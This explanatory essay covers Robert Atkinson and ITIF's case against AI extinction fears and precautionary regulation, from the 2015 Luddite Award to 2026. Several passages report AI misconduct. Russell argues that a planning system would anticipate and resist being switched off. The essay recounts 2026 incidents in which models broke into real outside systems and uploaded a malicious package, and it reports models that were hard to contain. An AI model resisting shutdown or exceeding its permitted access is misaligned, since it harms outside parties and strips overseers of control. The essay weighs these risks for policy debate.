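# Robert D. Atkinson on AI Doom, Precautionary Regulation and Competition with China

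## Atkinson, ITIF and the 2015 Luddite Award

Robert D. Atkinson is a Washington-based writer on technology and economic policy. In 2006 he founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, and ran it for the next twenty years. Since 2015 he has argued that fears of artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity are science fiction, and that governments that act on them will give up economic growth without any benefit.

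Atkinson came to the subject from economic development, not computing. According to his ITIF profile, *Robert D. Atkinson*, he has a doctorate in city and regional planning from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He was a project director at the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment, ran an economic policy council in Rhode Island, and was vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank. He has served on advisory bodies under every administration from Clinton's to Biden's and has testified before Congress more than thirty times. His books include *Innovation Economics* (2012) and *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024). Daniel Castro, who had worked at ITIF since 2007, succeeded him as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026), and Atkinson is now a senior fellow.

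ITIF publishes reports and commentary, testifies to legislatures and holds events. Its Center for Data Innovation produces much of its work on AI. ITIF states as a first principle that innovation is "almost always a force for good", and holds that policy should nearly always err on the side of more of it. In its view, economic policy exists to raise income per head, and new technology is the main way to do that. Much of what Atkinson says about AI follows from these general views. If higher wages and better health come from faster innovation, then slowing it means losing some of both, and anyone who wants to slow it has to show that the benefit justifies the loss.

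ITIF's money comes largely from companies. *Our Supporters* names about sixty donors that gave ITIF more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX, the chip firms NVIDIA and TSMC, drug makers, telephone companies and a few family foundations. Many of these firms would lose from strict AI regulation, which is a reason to check Atkinson's claims with some care, though not to think them false. The list gives no amounts and covers only one recent year, so it does not show who funded ITIF in 2015, when Atkinson first took up the question of AI and extinction.

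That question was then new to most people in Washington. An existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about it mostly have in mind superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom held that a machine could combine great ability with almost any goal, and that nearly any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. Such a machine might therefore seriously harm people even if it bore them no ill will.

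Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had put the worry more bluntly. In October 2014 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. He was leaning towards some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international, and added a line that was widely quoted: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies such risks, has his remarks in full. In December Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself faster and faster while humans evolved slowly. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) also reported that he called the primitive AI of the day very useful.

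### The debate of June 2015

ITIF held a public debate in Washington on 30 June 2015 on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. According to ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Castro opened the event. Atkinson sat on the panel with four researchers. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech both worked on robots.

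In his technical argument, Atkinson expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality", as CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) quoted him, and he thought intentionality was a very long way off. Philosophers use that word for the way a thought can be about something, but he seems to have used it in the more everyday sense of wanting something. On that reading, a machine may calculate brilliantly without wanting anything, and so it will not turn on its makers.

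Russell replied that the danger does not depend on intentions. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) gives the reasoning. A system that handles more information than you can and looks further ahead is a problem if its goals are not quite yours, whatever is going on inside it. The goals will probably differ, because nobody knows how to write down what human beings value. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for. You cannot rely on switching off a system that misbehaves, because one that plans well enough will have anticipated that. In Russell's words, "it's already outthought you". The system doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task, and a good planner allows for whatever might stop it.

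Russell's argument seems right as a reply to the point about intentionality. A chess program wants nothing in any ordinary sense, but it still beats its human opponent because it picks moves by how well they serve an objective. The argument leaves open whether anyone will build a system with that much foresight that can act far beyond a chessboard. Veloso addressed this question, saying that robots that play soccer very well by 2050 will still not know how to scramble eggs or walk down a corridor. That is a better argument for calm than Atkinson's, but it rests on how narrow the machines of the day were, and it gets weaker as systems become able to do more things. Soares agreed that several breakthroughs were still missing and, when asked for a date, said "somewhere between five and 150 years".

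The panellists agreed more about what to do than the tone of the evidence suggests. Atkinson agreed that researchers should already be working on safety precautions for future systems, and InsideSources reported that he supported funding this work. He wanted AI research as a whole doubled or tripled. He objected to the way experts talked about the risks. If they kept describing doomsday scenarios, he said, policymakers and reporters would seize on them, research could lose funding, and a backlash could halt work that would cure diseases and relieve poverty. He told the other panellists that their earlier statements suggested "we could all die", and FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of them of Luddism.

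Soares answered that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would matter enormously, and that nobody was asking for AI research to stop. Soares objected that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, while very little effort went into making them do what people want. Soares conceded to Atkinson that the press could hardly run an interview on the subject without two pictures of the Terminator. Arkin thought AI researchers could not be left to judge their own work ("We are an arrogant crew") and later suggested that applicants for federal science grants should explain the social implications of what they were building.

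Nobody on the stage opposed safety research. They disagreed about whether scientists who think there is some chance of catastrophe should say so where legislators can hear. Atkinson wanted them to tone it down because of a forecast he made about budgets, which can be checked.

### The award

ITIF had started its Luddite Awards the year before. The name comes from Ned Ludd and the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century, and Atkinson uses "neo-Luddism" for opposition to new technology in general. The first award, for 2014, went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to the public.

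On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for the second award and invited the public to vote online. They included states that restricted automatic licence plate readers, the paper industry for opposing electronic labelling, California's governor and the Center for Food Safety. The first entry on the list was "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and ITIF named Musk and Hawking.

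Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quoted the nomination at length. In it, ITIF attributed to Bostrom the view that superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". ITIF said that people are right to admire AI such as IBM's Watson and the Nest thermostat, but that anyone who expects such devices to take over the world misunderstands the technology. It considered it debatable whether AI will ever become fully autonomous, but beyond debate that this is far off, "more like a century than a decade". It therefore called it premature to worry about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, "becoming self-aware".

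In making this forecast, ITIF did not say what would count as full autonomy, and it shifted within one sentence from autonomy to self-awareness, a different property that Russell's argument did not rely on. The decade ended in December 2025. AI can now do a great deal that Watson and the thermostat could not, but without a definition the forecast cannot be clearly marked right or wrong. ITIF's real disagreement with the people on its list was about whether something a century away is worth worrying about now, not about the date. Hawking's horizon was also a century. He had said in May 2015, as CIO's report of the debate noted, that machines could outpace humans within the next hundred years.

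The nomination also repeated the warning about money more sharply, saying that a continued campaign against AI could dry up research funding, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI" (Kurzweil Library, *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’*, 2015). Atkinson asked what legislator would want to be the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

A second entry on the list named Hawking again, this time with the linguist Noam Chomsky, for seeking a ban on "killer robots". Atkinson argued that replacing soldiers with robots would spare a military's own people, and that designers might program the weapons to engage only enemy combatants, which could reduce civilian deaths. Gizmodo Australia quoted both points and found the second hard to believe. This dispute is about arms control, and someone could take either side of it while dismissing superintelligence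 as a fantasy. But press reports conflated the two entries, an understandable mistake given the overlap in names. Inverse's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* put Musk among the alarmists for signing an open letter against autonomous weapons that July, and Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, counted the letter's signatories among the winners.

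ITIF announced in January 2016 that the apocalypse entry had won with 27 percent of the vote after a month of voting. That is well above the 10 percent each of the ten entries would have received in an even split, but the vote was an open online poll, and the announcement didn't include the number of voters. The result probably measures little more than what people who follow ITIF found most annoying that year.

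Atkinson partly withdrew the charge when he discussed the award. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called Musk and Hawking pioneers who had nonetheless given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood by demonising AI. He found it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". These comments are sensible, but they make the award look odd. ITIF had defined its target as people who hold back new technology, yet it gave the prize to people who, by its president's own description, were advancing the technology and had said alarming things about it.

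The February 2016 ACM Ubiquity commentary *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* criticized the award's format, comparing it to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire mocked supposedly wasteful public spending from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire often targeted research projects, and the fear of public ridicule made scientists more timid, so ITIF had borrowed a device with a record of discouraging innovation. Like ITIF, the commentary objected to baseless scares, such as those over vaccines, but it argued that the honest response to a bad argument is to show where it goes wrong. It also raised the possibility that the award was meant to please ITIF's corporate donors, but offered no evidence for this.

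### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, gave the fullest answer, responding to ITIF's claims one at a time within three days of the nominations. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the reply. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, mentioned that Russell sat on the institute's board. Russell also had a grant from the institute, so both sides had a financial interest in the question.

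They first objected to the label "Luddite". Thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting beneficial AI and opposing autonomous weapons. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and control theory, had both warned that machines smarter than people might be a problem. If all these people, Gates and Musk were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They argued that safety research was meant to let AI continue, and pointed to the $10 million that Musk and the $15 million that the Leverhulme Foundation had put towards it. In his January statement, Atkinson more or less concedes this point.

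They cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons as a precedent. Biologists and chemists had backed those bans, and both sciences went on to flourish. President Nixon, who proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, had stressed that it would not harm American security. They also charged that Atkinson appeared to want researchers to hide risks to humanity so as not to endanger their grants. He had not put it that way, but he had asked people who believed in a risk to speak of it less because such talk might hurt funding, and it is hard to see how they could have complied without withholding something.

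Their third point concerned the claim that long-term safety research is unnecessary and may make AI lose its funding. They wrote that ITIF never argued that the research was unnecessary. Instead, it misdescribed Bostrom, needlessly brought up self-awareness, and declared the date beyond debate, although surveys of AI researchers showed answers from "never" to fairly soon. ITIF's own panel had disagreed about the date six months earlier. Even if the date is far off, the hardest questions may take decades to answer, so when to start depends on how long that work takes as well as on when the answers will be needed.

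The reply's strongest argument is about lead time, because it accepts ITIF's timescale of a century and still reaches the opposite conclusion. Russell and Tegmark were less fair in saying that ITIF thought safety research unnecessary. Atkinson had said in June, sitting beside Russell, that such work should already be happening. His statement is harder to reconcile with the nomination, in which ITIF called the worry premature and treated money for controlling AI as what would be left once the real funding had gone. In January Atkinson praised Musk for spending on safety. His settled view was probably that safety engineering is acceptable as long as nobody justifies it by citing the risk of extinction, which is roughly the position he elaborated in a 2016 report on AI "myths".

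Russell and Tegmark reversed the prediction about funding. They suggested that actual failures, such as the stock market's "Flash Crash", damage public confidence, and that a field without answers on control risks more of them. Meanwhile, the debate about AI risk had been intensifying for two years, and the field had more investment than ever before.

### What happened to the money

By the end of 2015 the prediction already looked doubtful. That December Musk and others had founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, with a commitment of $1 billion; several reporters noticed that ITIF's nomination did not mention it. The two gifts for safety research that Russell and Tegmark listed total $25 million, one fortieth of that sum. OpenAI described its own work as AI for the benefit of humanity, which blurs the line between enabling AI and controlling it, but even so, funding was not limited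 to control.

Atkinson was thinking mainly of government budgets, so pointing to private and philanthropic money does not fully answer him. But federal support did not collapse either. ITIF's list of its own policy successes includes an executive order on AI by President Trump, which ITIF says reflected its call for more federal action to support the industry.

The summary of an article Atkinson published on 22 October 2026 includes the line "AI investment is booming". In the article, he describes a boom in semiconductors and data centres, both of which enable AI, and complains that the rest of American manufacturing has not shared in it. Atkinson (2026), in *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?*, expected a few hiccups and then robust, sustained growth. By then the worry was that investors were too enthusiastic, which was nearly the opposite of what he had feared in 2015.

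Atkinson also cannot say that the alarm died down before it could have its effect. That same October he published an essay against "techno-doom panics" and spoke in a debate on whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The campaign he warned about continued for eleven years, and the money did not dry up.

Atkinson could still reply that investment would have been larger without the alarm, which is possible but untestable. He could also reply that he only said funding "could potentially" suffer. That is true, but it weakens his case for asking scientists to keep quiet about a danger they thought real, because an unquantified possibility of smaller budgets was little to weigh against Soares's five percent.

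The effect may also have run the other way. According to Inverse, Musk and the other founders started OpenAI ostensibly to keep AI from being used to harm people. Russell and Tegmark called its billion dollars arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history, and a large share of the money came from someone on ITIF's list.

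## The 2016 report on AI "myths" and its case against extinction risk

In June 2016, five months after the Luddite Award, Atkinson set out his case at greater length in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, which addresses five common fears about AI. HuffPost then published a shorter version, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, just before a White House discussion of the technology's social and economic effects.

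Atkinson wrote for policymakers and still feared the backlash he had warned of in 2015. He blamed critics "driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance", and argued that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors". He called the fears myths and replied briefly to each.

| The fear | Atkinson's answer |
|---|---|
| AI will destroy most jobs | It will raise productivity growth modestly, as earlier technologies did, and have no effect on the number of jobs or the unemployment rate |
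| AI will make us stupid | It will help us make smarter decisions |
| AI will destroy privacy | It will have no effect, because laws already cover most uses of data |
| AI will bring bias and abuse | In most cases it will be less biased than people are |
| Machines will take over and may exterminate us | We will be lucky if they "become smart enough to make us a sandwich" |

Atkinson answers the first four myths mostly by comparing AI with what came before it, which is a sensible approach. For example, he grants that a system that relies on biased data can produce discriminatory results, but points out that human decisions are full of bias too. Anyone can check that claim by measuring bias in both. Extermination has no precedent to compare with, so he has to argue from how fast technology moves and how people decide what to build.

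Atkinson's description of the fear also isn't quite right. He writes that super-intelligent machines will "decide they are better off without humans", but Russell had told him a year earlier, on the same stage, that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals is dangerous even if it never decides that. In the shorter version, Atkinson quotes Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children" and explains that the AI would first have killed us all. But in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the phrase to describe a rich and technologically advanced society of machines, none of them conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

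### Whether anyone can build it

Atkinson first argues that nobody is likely to build a machine as intelligent as a person. He gives three reasons: the growth in chips' processing power is slowing, progress in AI "outside of deep learning is relatively modest", and machines and human minds are "completely different systems". If the first two are true, such a machine will take longer to build, perhaps much longer, but only the third could show that nobody will ever build one.

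The point about chips was fair. For decades engineers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and by 2016 the trend was slowing. ITIF (2017) repeated the point in slides on AI and work, under the heading "Moore's Law is Not a Law". But developers aren't limited to the speed of one chip, because they can split the training of a large model efficiently across thousands of processors. A company with enough money can therefore keep adding computing power after individual chips have stopped improving quickly. Much of the boom in semiconductors and data centres that Atkinson himself described in October 2026 comes from companies doing this.

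His remark about deep learning has held up less well. Deep learning, which means training large networks of simple computing units on a great deal of data, was already the fastest-moving part of the field, and this is presumably why he made an exception for it. Atkinson may well have been right that everything else was progressing slowly, but that didn't matter, because deep learning produced the language models that now write software and answer the public's questions.

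METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to measure that advance. It estimates how long various tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't amount to human-level intelligence, because a computer can check the answers to these tasks, which isn't true of most work, and failing half the time would be unacceptable in an employee. But people who thought in 2016 that slower progress in chips would hold AI back would not have expected anything close to these results.

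Atkinson's third reason combines two separate claims. The first is that a computer will not think the way a person does. This is probably right, but it is little evidence for the second claim, which is about what machines will be able to do. In his own comparison, a tractor works nothing like a horse, yet it replaced the horse. The argument about risk depends on the second claim, because a system that can plan, write code and find weaknesses in other people's computers can do damage however it arrives at its plans. Atkinson gives no argument for moving from the first claim to the second.

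He quotes a better one from Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, who advised him on the report. "We generalize from performance to competence", Brooks says, and so we overestimate machines. If a person translates a Chinese menu well, you can assume that she could also talk to the waiter, but you can't assume that of a program. This was a good warning about the systems of 2016, nearly all of which did only one kind of task. It has less force now that people use the same model for programming problems and tax questions, but it is still a reason not to read too much into any single test, including METR's.

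The sandwich joke has a similar problem. Making a sandwich takes physical skill, and a machine without that skill could still do a lot of harm through a network connection.

### "Largely safe"

Atkinson also argues that even if somebody can build human-level machines, they will stay under human control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", with benefits that outweigh the costs. He adds that we treat all technologies in the marketplace this way.

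He often reasons like this. In the same report he says that AI will make fewer mistakes than people, because otherwise nobody will use it. Speaking to Tews (2024) in *Busting Tech Myths*, he dismissed worries about AI's electricity use, saying the benefit must far outweigh the cost because "otherwise, we wouldn't do it". In an interview for The Bill Walton Show's *Is Technology a Force for Good or Evil*, he argued that any technology that gets to market must have value, because people want to buy it. Each time he infers from people's choices that a thing is worth having. This is a decent rule of thumb for phones and tractors, because buyers know roughly what they are getting, pay for it themselves, and can stop if it disappoints them.

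A machine as able as a person is a harder case. Its builders would have to know beforehand whether it is safe, bear most of the consequences if they were wrong, and be free to wait.

The most direct evidence on whether developers know beforehand comes from 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

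These incidents are evidence against the idea that a developer knows how a system will behave before building it. Anthropic employs many people to study this question, but it learned what its models would do in this situation only when they did it. The incidents do not show that extinction is likely, because the models were taking part in hacking exercises and could reach real computers because of someone's mistake.

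*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report from November 2026, came close to a direct test of Atkinson's sentence. It said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe it would be safe to release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back. Atkinson could fairly claim this as his mechanism at work, since companies with doubts about a product are hesitating to sell it. But he had said that nobody would build such machines, and the companies discovered the problem by building them. The difference between building and selling hardly matters for most products, because an unsafe product doesn't hurt the public while it stays in a laboratory, but Anthropic itself said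 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A company that builds a dangerous model keeps much of the profit if things go well, but if they go badly enough, everyone shares the loss, including people who never bought anything. Economists call this an externality, and it is the standard reason to expect a market to produce too much of something harmful. Atkinson's own example is cars. He told The Bill Walton Show that they kill 30,000 Americans a year, but asked whether you would want to live in a world without them. Most people would not. Yet cars became safer because engineers and legislators could study the crashes, and nobody can study an accident that kills everyone. "Largely safe" is reassuring about a product whose failures are small and separate, but much less so about one that could kill everyone in a single failure.

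Some of the people developing AI say they are in a race, which suggests they may not be free to wait. Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" on the way to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

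Nobody can measure odds like that, and some people took the post for fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Atkinson's argument relies on developers to judge whether their machines are safe enough to build. Hubinger's number may be far too high, as Atkinson could argue, but then at least some developers are bad judges of safety. If the number is about right, they are building something that is not largely safe.

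Atkinson's recommendations suggest that he did not rely entirely on this argument. As in the 2015 debate, he wanted more money for AI research, some of it to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". In citing Musk's remark about the demon, he noted in passing that Musk was worried "especially if actions are not taken" to keep such systems under human control. So both men thought that control takes work, but Atkinson assumed people would do it, while Musk feared they might not.

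### The argument about jobs

Atkinson has written far more about jobs than about extinction, and his arguments about jobs are stronger. Atkinson (2023) told a Senate forum that when a firm automates some of its work, its costs fall and it passes the savings on through lower prices or higher wages. People spend that money on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Economists call the contrary belief, that the amount of work is fixed, the lump of labour fallacy. He offered some good evidence. American output per hour has risen about sevenfold since 1900, and unemployment is no higher. In 2013 two Oxford researchers put 47 percent of American jobs at risk from new technology. By his account, they ranked insurance underwriters as the most exposed, yet the number of underwriters had grown by 16.4 percent by the end of 2021. The weakness in his argument is that new spending creates work but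 does not guarantee that people will do it. In the past, machines could not do most of the new jobs. Atkinson expects that to stay true, so his optimism about jobs depends partly on his doubts about what AI can do.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, which looks more like the modest boost Atkinson expects than an explosion. But the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 and stood 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Axios noted in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the gap comes from people whom firms never hired, and that the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Other jobs have more than made up the loss, as Atkinson would predict,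 but he had not expected the loss to be in white-collar work. A 2018 ITIF analysis found a correlation of −0.52 between an occupation's average wage and its risk of automation, meaning that lower-paid jobs tended to be at greater risk. Atkinson cited that result in his Senate statement, but added a caveat that has held up better than the analysis, that language models "may have more of an impact on some knowledge jobs".

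### What he has said since

Atkinson's conclusion about extinction has not changed since 2016, though his reasons have changed slightly. *Don't Fear AI* (Atkinson 2019), an essay for the European Investment Bank, is mainly about work and productivity and has no separate argument about extinction. In it he writes that machines that fully mimic the human brain will stay in Hollywood scripts "at least for the near future". In 2016 he had thought that even major advances in computing were highly unlikely to produce a machine with humanity's abilities. The new wording is more careful, but it makes the claim about timing, and Russell and Tegmark had already answered that safety work may take decades too.

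Much of the 2019 essay explains why new technology spreads slowly. Early versions are poor, firms don't scrap equipment that still works, and many wait for others to go first. The push-button lift dates from 1923, but it took until 1990 to eliminate most lift operators' jobs in the United States. This is a good argument about how long an economy takes to absorb a technology, but it has little bearing on how fast the technology improves, or on what one very capable system could do while most firms are still deciding whether to adopt it.

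By the time of the Senate statement, in November 2023, ChatGPT had been out for a year. Atkinson told the forum that language models are "just software" and that it was a mistake to think artificial general intelligence was imminent. He again quoted Brooks, who had compared the mistake to seeing more efficient car engines and expecting warp drives. Brooks wrote that in 2015, and ITIF had already used it in its 2017 slides. Atkinson quotes Brooks in the 2016 report, the 2019 essay and the Senate statement. Brooks is a distinguished roboticist, but a remark from 2015 is weak evidence about systems that nobody had built yet.

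David Moschella, rather than Atkinson, wrote ITIF's reply to that year's extinction warnings, *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). Moschella is a fellow at the think tank and used to run research at the market analysts IDC. Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and many others had just signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Moschella thought climate change was a closer comparison, because the risks of AI typically build up over time and leave room to respond. At first he thought the signatories "must be seeing something that I don't", but when they explained themselves he heard only familiar fears. His point about gradual risk is the most useful one in the essay, but it depends on how gradual the risk is. A doubling time of 3.6 months would not leave legislators much room. Omaar (2023), another ITIF colleague,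 gave the think tank's statement when the Senate held a forum on doomsday scenarios that December.

Atkinson and Moschella then wrote *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, a book about forty supposed myths, which ITIF announced in May 2024. One of the forty is that AI will exterminate us. Atkinson told The Bill Walton Show that people who believe this have watched too many Arnold Schwarzenegger films, and that some of the world's leading AI scientists had told him and Moschella it was nonsense. No doubt those scientists did say so, but Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios, so citing eminent scientists does little to support either side. Atkinson, who had worried in 2015 that the alarm would leave AI short of money, also complained that think tanks and advocacy groups had received $600 million in four years for work on existential risk, against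 an ITIF budget of around $5 million.

His October 2026 essay against "techno-doom panics" suggests that the events of that year did not change his mind, perhaps partly because of how he measures progress. In July 2024 he told Tews that the pace of technological change was "incredibly slow", citing American labour productivity, which he said had grown more slowly over the previous fifteen years or so than ever before. By that measure nothing very dramatic has happened since, because 2.1 percent is ordinary growth, but output per hour does not capture events such as a model breaking into another company's network.

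## Atkinson's case against precautionary AI regulation

Atkinson ended the 2016 report by advising governments, "We should operate on the innovation principle, not the precautionary principle." The two principles differ on who must prove what and when they must prove it.

Under the precautionary principle, a government restricts a technology that may cause serious harm without waiting for proof that it does. The principle began in environmental protection and later spread to public health and to dangerous technologies in general, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that applies it to extinction from AI. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay against the principle, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that its many versions share the idea that regulators should guard against potential harms "even if causal chains are unclear". Castro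 and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a strict version, in which the government limits a technology's use until its proponents show that it is safe.

Atkinson instead argues for an innovation principle, under which governments should assume that AI will be fundamentally good and address its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". The principle still allows some rules. Castro and McLaughlin, writing for ITIF, argue that competition, lawsuits and existing law can usually deal with a new product's risks, and that government should add a narrow rule where these are not enough and the harm would be more than minor. For example, they think it legitimate to regulate self-driving cars for safety, but not to hold them back because drivers may lose their jobs. ITIF still holds that a few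 concerns about AI need rules written for AI, but most do not.

Atkinson reasoned the same way about privacy. If people don't want government agencies to collect certain data, Congress can forbid it, whether or not the agencies use machine learning. The safety research he wanted governments to fund also fits the principle, because it restricts nobody.

He supports the principle with the statistical distinction between Type I errors (false alarms) and Type II errors (missed detections). For a regulator looking for dangerous products, a Type I error means blocking a good technology, and a Type II error means admitting a harmful one. Atkinson uses the terms more loosely, to say that AI "will produce some errors" but will reduce or eliminate many others. The regulator's version would serve his argument better. Newspapers report the harm when a regulator admits a bad product, but hardly anyone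 notices the patients who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious, and somebody should count the patients lost to delay. Which error is worse still depends on the technology.

### Two cases with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a program that finds tumours on scans. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If hospitals start using it today, it will save 1,000 lives a year by finding tumours that doctors miss. It will also make mistakes that kill 100 people in the first year. Doctors will notice the mistakes when patients come back ill, and the company will fix most of the faults, so the program's mistakes will kill only 20 people in the second year. A regulator could instead require two years of testing, which would remove all of these faults before release. That would prevent the 120 deaths from mistakes, but 2,000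 people whom the program would have saved would die during the testing.

The answer stays the same even if the program might be worse than the doctors. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it is, and that it would then cause 500 deaths before hospitals stopped using it. Releasing it now would still save about 1,170 lives on average over the two years (0.7 × 1,880 − 0.3 × 500).

Now suppose the company has a far more capable system. It would save a million lives a year by speeding up medical research, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control and killing all eight billion people. Two years of safety work would halve that chance. During the delay, two million people the system would have saved would die, but removing a 1 in 2,000 chance of eight billion deaths prevents four million deaths on average, so waiting is better. The company can't release the system and fix it later,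 because if it escaped control, everyone who could fix it would be dead.

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the safety work cuts the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 4,000. That threshold is low, and counting people not yet born would lower it further. But high stakes alone don't justify waiting. If nobody learned anything during the two years, or if another company released a similar system in the meantime, waiting would lead to two million deaths without making anyone safer.

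So the choice depends partly on whether AI's serious failures will follow smaller ones that people can learn from, as in the hospital. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that they will, since companies could study what went wrong. The choice also depends on whether a developer can withdraw a model, which is impossible once other people have copies. Even if neither condition holds, a delay is worthwhile only if safety research progresses in the meantime and competitors don't carry on developing AI as before.

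Castro and McLaughlin write that precaution "makes sense" for nuclear power, because getting it wrong can be catastrophic. They justify the innovation principle by saying that most innovations pose "modest and not irreversible risks". By that reasoning, the principle doesn't cover a technology that might kill everyone. They apply it to AI anyway because they think Musk's warnings are nonsense, and they quote an AI executive who compared building Skynet to accidentally building the space station out of Lego. Atkinson's version has no exception for catastrophe. He says only that AI will present some risks, "as every new technology does". Anyone who wants to use the innovation principle against rules on extinction risk must therefore first show that the risk is negligible, and Atkinson's arguments for that are the weakest part of his report.

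### Maynard and the ignored warnings

Six months before the report, Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University had objected to ITIF's approach in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (Maynard, 2015), a response to the Luddite Award. He agreed that innovation drives growth, but thought that ITIF had missed "by a mile" the importance of innovating responsibly. His evidence was *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2002 and followed with a second report in 2013. The agency collected cases, such as asbestos and the industrial chemicals called PCBs, in which people ignored or overlooked early warnings of possible harm and the damage followed. Maynard expected newer technologies to be harder to foresee, because they combine with one another, and a complex system tends to look great "right up to the moment it fails".

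His example of good practice was a summit on human gene editing, which the American and Chinese academies of sciences and the Royal Society had convened that December. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to make clinical use of edits that patients pass on to their children until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Scientific academies, which are hardly Luddite, were thus taking a position close to the strict version of the precautionary principle.

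Atkinson could agree with some of this. ITIF (2016) quotes him as saying that it is "not inappropriate" to ask that developers make AI safely. His complaint was about tone, as in the 2015 debate. His best answer to the agency's record is that it lists only warnings that came true, and judging how far to trust a warning also requires counting the false alarms. Castro and McLaughlin give some examples. In the 2000s, campaigners said that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons", which did not happen. Many European countries banned genetically modified crops that scientists overwhelmingly consider safe, and African countries that delayed approving them may have lost thousands of lives to malnutrition.

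Atkinson could add that asbestos is a poor example of the need for precaution. British factory inspectors were reporting injured lungs in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. For most of that century, governments failed to act on harm that had already appeared, and they should have acted even under the innovation principle.

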